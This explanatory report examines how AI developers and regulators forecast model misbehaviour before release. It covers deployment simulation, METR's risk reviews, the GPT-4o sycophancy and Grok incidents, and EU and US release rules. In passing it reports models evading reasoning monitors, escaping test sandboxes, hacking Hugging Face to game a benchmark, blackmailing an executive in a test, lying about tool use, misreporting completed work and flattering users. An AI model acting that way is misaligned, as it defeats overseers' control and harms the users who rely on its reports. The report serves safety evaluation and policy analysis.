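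The 96% figure also has limits, because a model may mention that it could be in a test without thinking this likely, or notice a test without saying so. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal workings to detect awareness that it doesn't write down. With that access, they can alter the model's internal activity while it works and see whether its behaviour changes. Reading a model's reasoning may also become less useful. GPT-6 Astra respects safety restrictions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, but eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that the model has more control over what appears in its reasoning and can sometimes evade monitors.

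If a model is just as suspicious when it works for real customers as it is in tests, its test scores may still apply to real use. Checking this requires comparing the tests with real use.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A developer has to combine all these signals into a single judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, does so by arguing that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The last claim rests partly on experience with earlier Anthropic models, which serve as a reference class. The report also acknowledges weaknesses in its argument: propensities might change suddenly as models grow, and evaluation awareness might be more common than the company thinks.

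METR published a review of this argument on October 20. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of their alignment training or the safeguards around them. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. It also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that the company had withheld from the public version.

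METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had earlier found that Anthropic did not adequately support its February conclusion that the catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low. Outside reviewers can also apply one standard to several companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the danger from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part voluntarily.

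An argument that rests on limited capabilities gets weaker as models become more capable. METR itself judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic still kept the rating at "low" in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed, but complained that such ratings amount to gathering a lot of data and then judging by intuition.

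The rating is also too coarse to identify an outlier. The August report, which covered Mythos 5, rated the risk as low. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 later received the same rating, although Mythos 5 had broken out of the weakened sandbox about 12 times as often as either of them. The ratings may be accurate about the chance of catastrophe, if none of the three models was capable enough to cause one. But a regulator who saw only the ratings could not have told which model was the outlier.

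## What released models did, compared with what was forecast

To find out whether test results carry over to real use, a developer has to measure the same behaviour before and after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI for four models in the GPT-5 series. They made their forecasts by deployment simulation, in which a new model answers real conversations people had with its predecessor. The forecasts were often good, but for the newest model they were no better overall than assuming it would behave like its predecessor.

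### How the simulation works

The researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations from which software has removed identifying details. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. For example, if someone had asked GPT-5.2 to look up a train fare, GPT-5.4 would receive the same request and might look up the fare or only claim to have done so.

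An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked. Another AI model grades each reply, following fixed instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, and the share of replies it flags becomes the forecast. After the release, the researchers grade real conversations with the new model in the same way. Because the grader is the same, many of its mistakes should affect the forecast and the later result about equally, though it could still miss the same deception both times.

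The study tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were forbidden content, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing search results. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. They left out business customers, uploaded files and OpenAI's coding agent, so the main results apply to ordinary chat.

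The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. These later forecasts came after the release, so a regulator deciding on release day would not have had them.

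### Whether a model can tell

Simulated conversations are much harder to recognize as tests than standard tests are. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations were real or tests, it classed 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and 99 to 100% of standard tests. The standard tests were usually recognizable by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". The realism of simulated conversations is a large advantage when testing models that often suspect they are being tested, as Mythos 5.2 does.

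Agents are harder to test this way because their next step depends on what their tools return. Running an unreleased agent on real systems could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge then compared a real session with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. At first, it picked the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the imitating model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. With these additions, the judge picked the simulated session 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

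### How accurate the forecasts were

The simulation was better than OpenAI's adversarial prompts at predicting whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. Those prompts are real messages that had previously made a model misbehave, and they cover nine kinds of forbidden content. In 13 cases, the rate of such content in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and the adversarial prompts in seven (54%).

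Extremist content accounts for half of the adversarial prompts' wrong answers. No model produced any in response to those prompts, so they showed no change for any of the three releases, and the researchers counted each release as a wrong answer. Excluding extremist content, the simulation is right in nine cases out of ten and the prompts in seven out of ten. Including it is still fair, because extremist content in real use rose more than fivefold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and the prompts did not detect the increase.

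Forecasting the exact rate is harder. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error was a factor of 1.5, so a forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically be about 15 or 6.7. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4.

| Misbehaviour (per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Closer guess |
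|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | Simulation |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | Simulation |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | Simulation |
| Misreporting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | Predecessor |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | Predecessor |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | Predecessor |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | Predecessor |

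The worst error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, which is 21 times as high. Using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast would have been wrong by a factor of only three. Calculator hacking is fairly harmless, but a similar error about a dangerous fault would have led OpenAI to believe that the problem had nearly disappeared when it was getting worse.

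To find the cause, the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, so any remaining error had to come from the simulation. They concluded that their largest errors arose mainly because the simulation didn't match the real ChatGPT system closely enough, not because users had started asking for different things. With a perfect match, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI has since fixed one suspected mismatch, in the software that generates the replies. That is encouraging, but the team diagnosed the problem with data from after the release.

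### When the predecessor is a good enough forecast

The simulation was about as accurate as assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The researchers had planned to score each forecast by how probable it made the results. If a forecast gives each reply a probability p of being bad, and a share k turn out to be bad, the penalty is −k log p − (1 − k) log(1 − p). Errors about common misbehaviour therefore add more to the penalty. The simulation had the lower penalty for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average penalty was slightly higher. If the two methods were equally good, the simulation would do at least this well 66% of the time (a p-value of 0.66).

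That result depends heavily on a few categories. Leaving out just the fabricated facts category would have put the simulation ahead. But the forecasts from March 6, which did exist on release day, were no better, with 11 wins out of 20 (p = 0.64).

The simulation was closer to the actual rate than the predecessor's rate was in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. The first result favours the simulation because it covers only categories in which the predecessor's rate was, by definition, wrong by at least that factor, and nobody knows on release day which categories those will be.

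A regulator would know in advance where the simulation forecasts a large change. On the published figures, the forecast differed from GPT-5.2's actual rate by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories. The forecast was closer than GPT-5.2's rate to the new model's actual rate in only four of them. The simulation forecast one large rise, in lying about tools, and that rise happened. But in three of the seven categories where it forecast a large fall, the rate rose. So its forecasts of large rises may deserve more trust than its forecasts of large falls, though one correct forecast of a rise is very little evidence.

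Some of those false reassurances are easy to correct by comparing one simulated rate with another. The forecast harassment rate for GPT-5.4 was 36.5 per 100,000, well below GPT-5.2's actual rate of 56.0. But simulating GPT-5.2 gave a rate of 37.6, so the simulation underestimated harassment in both models. Comparing the two simulated rates correctly predicts little change. GPT-5.4's actual rate was 63.4.

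The predecessor's rates are a good forecast for an ordinary release because most rates change so little. They are almost by definition a bad forecast for a dangerous outlier, such as a model that does harm ten times as often as its predecessor. The simulation could forecast an outlier better, but the GPT-5 series provides little evidence on this because none of its models was clearly an outlier. The table gives actual rates for five kinds of forbidden content.

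| Per 100,000 replies | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

In eight of the nine kinds of forbidden content the study compared across all four models, the highest rate was at most about five times the lowest. The exception was extremist content, whose rate rose from 0.1 per 100,000 replies in GPT-5 to 2.0 in GPT-5.1. The simulation forecast that the rate would only about double. Both rates are tiny, though, since 2.0 per 100,000 is four replies in a sample of 200,000.

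There is slightly better evidence that the simulation can detect a new kind of misbehaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found afterwards that their automated audit would have caught it before release. It was the only important new misbehaviour they knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied, and it was fairly common.

### What old conversations leave out

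A rare failure will probably not appear in the sample. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of including it. If people had 100 million conversations a day with the model, the failure would happen about ten times on the first day. OpenAI says the method as tested can't be expected to measure anything rarer than about once in 200,000 messages.

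Old conversations also contain requests that suited the old model, because few people ask a chatbot to break into a server if they know it can't. According to the study, its results don't show that the method would cope with a sudden jump in what models can do.

The simulation also replaces only one reply. If a conversation has 50 earlier replies, the old model wrote all of them, whereas after release the new model would write them. Preliminary experiments with simulating several turns showed no meaningful improvement, but they covered misbehaviour that a grader can spot in a single reply. A model that gradually draws someone into a delusion might look much less alarming when it takes over a conversation from a more sensible model.

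Outsiders can run a weaker version of the test using public data. With 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The public version of the test correctly identified the better-behaved of two models 64% of the time. A regulator could use it to check a developer's claims roughly, but not to settle a close case.

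### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The simulation missed that GPT-5.4 would more often encourage emotional reliance and reinforce delusional beliefs, among other increases. These harms are similar to those in one of ChatGPT's best-known failures a year earlier, when an update to GPT-4o, then the default model, made it sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

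According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update did well on tests of maths, coding and general chat, and passed safety tests, which mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. A small group of users also tried it and liked it. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before release, even though sycophancy was against its own guidelines for models. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

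OpenAI says some of its testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the update too eager to keep people talking and to validate them, and that employees set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because the numbers were good, and later called this the wrong decision. As with the engineers' memos about airliners, the value of such a warning depends on how often the same team objects to updates that turn out fine.

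The release took two days and finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from users' complaints that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted roughly five days.

The underlying problem lasted much longer, because the version OpenAI restored, from late March, was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Since March, he had been getting puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. But the company wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of distress, and it didn't replace the model with a less validating one, GPT-5, until August.

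OpenAI corrected the extreme version within days and the milder one after more than four months. The milder version was also the baseline for testing the update. Comparing a model with its predecessor can show that the model has become worse, but not that the predecessor was acceptable.

It is unclear how much harm the sycophantic versions did. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so some would have had a crisis anyway. After GPT-5 came out, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Those conversations took place after the earlier versions were replaced, so the estimate can't show how much worse those versions were.

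### Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025

OpenAI mainly blamed GPT-4o's training, in which it had added a reward for replies that users gave a thumbs-up. When xAI's chatbot, Grok, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X, xAI instead blamed Grok's instructions.

According to xAI's timeline, reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 brought old instructions back into use. They told Grok to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering and not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The company noticed the offensive replies the next morning and switched Grok's replies off after 16 hours. It then removed instructions one at a time to find the ones responsible.

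xAI seems to have had no test that could catch Grok's antisemitism. In a letter to members of Congress obtained by Jewish Insider, xAI wrote that it conducts "extensive evaluations" before any update, but that the update behind the incident was unintended. If so, nobody had a reason to test Grok that night. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), from Senator Hickenlooper's office, lawmakers had asked whether any of xAI's tests measured the risk of promoting antisemitism. After the incident, xAI said it had added more tests.

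Grok's record would have been a better warning than any test of the model. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) lists earlier failures that also came from Grok's instructions. In February, an employee told it to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. In May, an unauthorised change to the instructions made it bring up "white genocide" in answers about baseball and taxes. xAI then promised to stop employees from changing the instructions without review. Two such failures in five months were good reason to expect a third, whichever model Grok was using.

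### Whether to blame the model or its instructions

xAI told Congress that the underlying model was unaffected, because nobody had changed its training or its internal numbers. The experiments with individual lines support part of this, since they suggest that Grok wouldn't have behaved so badly without the old instructions. They don't show that the model had no fault of its own. A model that praises Hitler because someone told it to be blunt and engaging is fragile, and another might have followed the same instructions without doing so. Giving identical instructions to several models would separate the two explanations.

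GPT-4o's failure probably had both causes. Fortune (2025) reports that a well-known hacker said he had extracted the model's hidden instructions from before and after OpenAI's correction, and that the earlier set included "match the user's vibe". OpenAI first changed the instructions, which it says quickly removed much of the harm, but it still decided to replace the model.

The distinction matters for forecasting because a developer can change a model's instructions at any time after the release decision. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical kind of misbehaviour, rates varied more from week to week for the same model than from one model to the next. Changes in instructions and in what people ask may explain part of this. A forecast that is accurate on release day could therefore be out of date within a month.

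### Failures during testing in 2026

Some of the most serious failures of 2026 involved models that the public couldn't use. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, hundreds of agents coordinated through a message board and hacked Hugging Face to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. They were running an unreleased model that was supposed to have no internet access. Altman has called the attack the most severe incident OpenAI has seen. A letter from Representative Casar's office says the model was reportedly active on the internet for days undetected, and that Anthropic failed to notice its own models' attacks for months.

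| Case | Checks beforehand | Time until the developer noticed | Time until it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, July 2025 | Apparently none of this change | Less than half a day | 16 hours |
| GPT-4o, April update | Ability and safety tests, user trial, hands-on testing | About 3 days | About 5 days |
| GPT-4o, March version | Not known in detail | First emails within weeks | More than 4 months |
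| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | Test environment meant to be closed | Days | Not known |
| Anthropic's models, 2026 | Test environments meant to be closed | Months | Not known |

Developers noticed the most visible failures fastest. Grok posted in public, and GPT-4o's flattery was obvious to anyone who used it. The harm from the March version built up slowly in private conversations, and the attacks were recorded in logs that nobody was reading closely. Fast detection in the famous cases is therefore weak evidence that developers would quickly notice less visible failures.

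In 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that users liked, despite its testers' doubts. In contrast, the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved model, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model was less lazy than before but sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

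### Why AI models have no accident rates

Nobody can yet compare these models by accident rate, the way Boeing compares airliners, because counts of harm are unreliable and outsiders rarely know how much each model is used.

A large number of incidents can be misleading without the number of runs that produced them. In September 2026, Mills reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken problematic steps. The total includes tests as well as real use, and failed attempts as well as successful ones. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused harm. Companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in which it couldn't otherwise solve the task, so a million such runs would produce 15,000 incidents, all in testing.

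Public databases, by contrast, contain very few incidents. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers build mainly from news reports, held 1,200 incidents in October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) explains that only a very small fraction of the incidents in the media reach the database, almost all through English-language reports. Journalists also prefer surprising or controversial stories. The database's contents therefore depend more on reporting than on how often incidents occur.

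*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters an incident must pass to enter an incident database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it and report it. The database must then pick up the report and judge it relevant. The biases at each stage multiply. Suppose incidents involving a famous chatbot have an 80% chance of passing each filter, and those involving an obscure one have a 50% chance. About 26% of the famous chatbot's incidents would reach the database, compared with 1.6% of the obscure one's. If the two were equally safe and equally widely used, the famous one would still appear to cause about 17 times as much harm, enough to look like a dangerous outlier.

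Reporting also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) tried to compare an index of incidents with the growth in AI use. It notes that public excitement about AI increases both use and reporting, so incidents can seem to rise with use even if the risk per use hasn't changed. Later, as AI becomes routine, journalists may stop covering ordinary failures, and the count may fall even if failures haven't become rarer. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* proposes correcting for these changes in reporting with Google search trends, and using indirect measures of exposure where direct ones are missing. That might reveal whether mental-health chatbots in general are becoming more dangerous, but it is too crude to compare one model with another.

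Even a complete list of incidents would often not identify the model responsible. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, links each one to the companies that provided and deployed the AI system, but in its main analysis not to the supplier of a general-purpose model inside it. That suits a study of what companies disclose to investors, but calculating a model's accident rate would require linking a harmful reply from a small company's app to the specific version of the model the app runs on. The study links more incidents to OpenAI than to any listed company it covers except Alphabet, but this may only be because many people use ChatGPT and journalists write about it.

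Developers can do much better with their own records. OpenAI's rates for the GPT-5 series are the closest equivalent to Boeing's table, because they divide misbehaviour by replies and use the same definitions for every model. But they count bad replies, whereas Boeing's table counts accidents. GPT-5.4 reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs in 5.2 of every 100,000 replies. If it wrote a billion replies in a week, 52,000 of them would do this, but the rate doesn't show how many of their readers were harmed.

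## How release rules use comparison with earlier models

Even without reliable accident rates, a regulator can require developers to compare a new model with an earlier one. Under the European Union's Code of Practice, a developer can skip some of the checks required for other advanced models if its new model seems no riskier than an accepted earlier model, called a *safe reference model*.

### The European test

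Under the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), developers compare a new model with earlier ones separately for each kind of large-scale risk, so a model could pass for one kind and fail for another. They must cover four kinds: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over the model, major cyberattacks and mass manipulation.

A model must meet three conditions to count as "similarly safe or safer". First, the developer must not foresee any materially different way for the harm to happen. Second, the model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, though the developer may ignore small increases that don't add material risk. These benchmarks can be quick, lightweight tests. Third, the developer must know of no difference in the model's design, abilities, propensities or safeguards likely to make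 it materially riskier.

The developer also has to leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and missing information, but the Code gives no number. Suppose the reference model solves 60% of 200 hacking tasks and the new one solves 58%. With so few tasks, the new model could easily be the better hacker. The developer would need it to score about 52% or lower to be 95% confident that it isn't, because an equally skilled model would have only a 5% chance of scoring that low. With 5,000 tasks, a score of 58% would be low enough.

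The reference model is usually one of the developer's own. A rival's model qualifies only if the developer has all the information needed to assess it fully, including its internal numbers. The rule therefore compares a new model with its predecessors much more often than with its peers.

### What passing removes

| Duty | Other models | Models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation before release | Yes, if the developer can find qualified evaluators | No |
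| Free access for outside evaluators after release, including to a version with the fewest safeguards | Yes | No |
| Updated report every six months on the developer's most capable models | Yes, unless the model hasn't changed or a more capable one will follow within a month | No, if the model passes for every risk |
| Published summary of the report | Yes, where needed to assess or reduce risk | No |
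| Developer's own risk assessment, report to the regulator and reports of serious incidents | Yes | Yes |

The developer has to explain to the regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, why both the reference model and the new model qualify, but can send this explanation as late as release day. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 working days later. The developer must send an interim report in the meantime, but it doesn't have to include the comparison. So the regulator may not see the comparison until three weeks after release.

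The public may never read it, because the Code requires published summaries only under limited conditions. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, criticised this limit for making it harder for outsiders to examine developers' safety practices.

A reference loses its status if the developer has reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable. The developer then has six months, a long time in this industry, to find another reference for the newer model or complete the checks it skipped. Suppose Anthropic had released a small model in July 2026 with Mythos 5 as its reference, and the hacking incidents had disqualified Mythos 5 in August. Anthropic would have had until February 2027 to complete the missing checks, and might have replaced the small model by then.

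Other parts of the Code could require faster action. If a serious incident involving the reference undermines the case for the newer model, the developer must update its report within a reasonable time. If the developer then judges the risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it.

### Whether the rule would catch an outlier

The rule catches models with dangerous new abilities more reliably than it catches models that behave badly. Suppose 50 of 1,000 new models are outliers. Half of these have dangerous new abilities, and the benchmarks catch all 25. The other half are no more capable than ordinary models but far more reckless. If 40% of ordinary models score low enough to pass, about 40% of the reckless ones will too. Then 380 ordinary models and ten outliers pass, so 2.6% of the passing models are outliers, compared with 5% of all models.

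The condition about known differences should catch some reckless models, but only if the developer knows how they behave. Anthropic, for example, knew of no such difference when it released Mythos 5. The condition also gives developers a reason to test less, because they will then know of fewer differences. To counter this, the Code requires state-of-the-art evaluations, including open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour.

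An update like the sycophantic GPT-4o might also pass a comparison with earlier models without any dishonesty by the developer, because OpenAI didn't foresee the update's effect and the previous version, the natural reference, was sycophantic too.

Models released before the Code's publication on July 10, 2025, can serve as references even if they never went through its full assessment. One is Claude Opus 4, which tried to blackmail an executive in 96% of runs of an Anthropic test. If Anthropic used it as the reference for loss of control, a new model with the same blackmail rate would be no worse on that measure. The AI Office could object that the blackmail result is a reason to doubt the reference, but the Code doesn't specify how bad a test result has to be to count as one.

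This concession to older models matters less over time. An older model can serve as the reference for a new one only if the new one is about as capable or less capable, and few developers want their leading model to be no better than one from mid-2025.

### How aviation treats derivatives

American aviation rules also let manufacturers rely on earlier approvals. A derivative aircraft normally has to meet the safety rules in force when the manufacturer applies. But older rules can cover parts that the change doesn't affect, changes that the FAA doesn't consider significant, and cases where meeting the new rules would be impractical or add little safety. The 737 MAX, approved under a certificate from 1967, kept an older system for alerting pilots to faults.

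Small changes can add up under such a rule. Each generation of the Boeing 737 resembled the one before, but the MAX was very different from the aircraft of 1967. The Code seems to guard against this. Any reference model released since the Code's publication must have undergone the full assessment, and a model released under the exemption has undergone only part of it. On that reading, a developer can't use one exempt model to justify exempting the next.

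In other ways, the Code is more lenient. The FAA decides whether a change to an aircraft is significant, whereas an AI developer decides whether its own model passes. The effects of a change are also easier to work out for an aircraft than for an AI model. New engines don't alter the seat belts, but retraining a model to write better software can change how it answers medical questions.

Congress tightened the rules for derivative aircraft after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 directed the FAA to have changes evaluated for their effects on the whole aircraft. It also required manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can alter the flight path without a command from the pilots, and how it can fail. A similar rule for AI would require developers to test an updated model broadly, even if they meant to change only one ability,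 and to disclose even the training changes they consider harmless.

Congress later weakened one of its own reforms. The 2020 act barred the FAA from certifying large airliners without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022. Boeing was still trying to certify two more versions of the MAX, and argued that pilots would be safer if all versions had the same alerts. Congress let both keep the older system in return for other safety improvements. Boeing's argument had some merit, because familiar controls can prevent mistakes, but the exemption also saved the company a great deal of trouble.

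### Why an exemption can still make sense

Exempting familiar models gives the few experts who can examine new kinds of model more time to do so. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before its enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

Under the Code, 20 working days is enough for most evaluations. Suppose outside evaluators have 200 working days a year for 40 models. If they examine every model, each gets five days. If 30 models pass the comparison and the evaluators skip them, the other ten get 20 days each. In the earlier example, 6.6% of the models that fail the comparison are outliers, against 2.6% of those that pass, so evaluators can reasonably spend most of their time on the models that fail.

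The exemption would be easier to defend if evaluators also checked a few exempt models at random. If they found serious problems in these as often as in non-exempt models, the AI Office would know that the comparison wasn't working. Without such checks, problems in exempt models would be less likely to be found, and the rule could seem more accurate than it is.

### What the American state laws require

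California and New York rely on disclosure and don't require developers to compare a new model with its peers. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) explains that large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and review it every year. They must also publish information about each new or substantially modified frontier model before or when they release it.

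New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Under the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate), a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a release report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. It can publish the report and release the model on the same day, and no official has to approve either. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) says the governor's amendments brought the act closer to California's law, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that it borrows California's language on release reports.

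Under the New York law, a large developer must file a disclosure statement before it releases a frontier model in the state. The statement covers the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, not the safety of its models, so the requirement is not a licence. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, including for breaking the developer's own framework.

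The law involves some limited comparisons. A developer must decide whether an updated model differs enough from the earlier version to need a new report. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes information that people can already find elsewhere, unless the only other source is another AI model. A developer therefore can't excuse dangerous answers by pointing out that a rival's model gives them too.

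Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor might notice that one model behaved much worse than the developer's others, but developers release models every few months, so a yearly audit could easily come too late to affect its release.

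### How far the EU has enforced its rules

The EU has stronger powers than these states but has only begun to use them. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission has been able since August 2, 2026 to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

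In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models escaped from tests and hacked other organisations. On December 6, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The AI Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers incidents that happened during testing.

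The Commission also relies heavily on what companies tell it. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament argue that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and that the EU needs to be able to verify claims such as test results. This reliance is a particular problem for the reference model rule, because the developer chooses the reference, judges the differences and runs most of the tests.

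### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can get better evidence by releasing a model to a few people first. The Code lists this among possible safeguards and suggests starting with vetted users, then widening access as monitoring results come in. If an outlier causes one serious harm per 100,000 conversations, it would cause three on average in the first 300,000, with a 95% chance of at least one.

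How the developer should interpret those harms depends on how often ordinary models cause them. Suppose an ordinary model causes one serious harm per million conversations and 1 model in 20 is an outlier. The table assumes the developer notices every harm and that harms occur independently.

| Serious harms in 300,000 conversations | Chance that the model is an outlier |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 3.4% |
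| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 78% |
| 4 | 97% |

A single harm lowers the probability that the model is an outlier to slightly below the original 5%, because an outlier would usually have caused more harms. The developer should still investigate the harm, because finding a fault that is likely to recur would matter more than the number of harms.

After a stage without harm, the developer must decide how fast to expand. Seeing no harm in 300,000 conversations is consistent with a rate of about one harm per 100,000. At that rate, another 3 million conversations would lead to 30 harms, but another 300,000 would lead to only three. With week-long stages, expanding tenfold each time takes the model from 300,000 conversations a week to 300 million in three weeks, while doubling each time takes about ten weeks.

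The 737 MAX fleet grew so slowly that it took 22 months to make about 300,000 flights, the number of conversations in this example. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would pass that number in under five minutes, long before anyone could investigate a complaint. Each stage of a release should therefore last long enough for people to notice and report harm.

A staged release would miss many of the worst outliers. If a model causes a catastrophe once in 10 million conversations, there is a 3% chance of seeing one in the first 300,000. Harm that builds up over months, such as emotional dependence, may also not appear in time. Vetted users are unlikely to include criminals or people in a mental health crisis, and a model may behave better if it detects close monitoring by its developer. Users may also not report the harms they see. If a harm has a 95% chance of occurring at least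 once during the staged release, but users report only half of all cases, the developer has a 78% chance of hearing about at least one.

Staging also offers little protection once people can download the model, because the developer can't withdraw their copies.

### When to hold a model back

The decision to delay a release depends on the chance that the model is an outlier, the harm an outlier would do, and the cost of waiting. Suppose a month's delay costs users $20 million in lost benefits, and an outlier would do $500 million of harm before its developer withdrew it. If the delay would let the developer find and fix any outlier, delaying is worthwhile when the chance of an outlier exceeds 20/500, or 4%.

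In the earlier example with a 5% base rate, a model that passed the test had a 1.2% chance of being an outlier, and a flagged model had a 30% chance. The threshold is 4%, so the developer should release the model that passed and hold back the flagged one. An untested model has a 5% chance, just above the threshold, so the developer should hold it back too. But if the developer would find the fault in only half of outliers, the threshold doubles to 8%, and holding back the untested model no longer makes sense.

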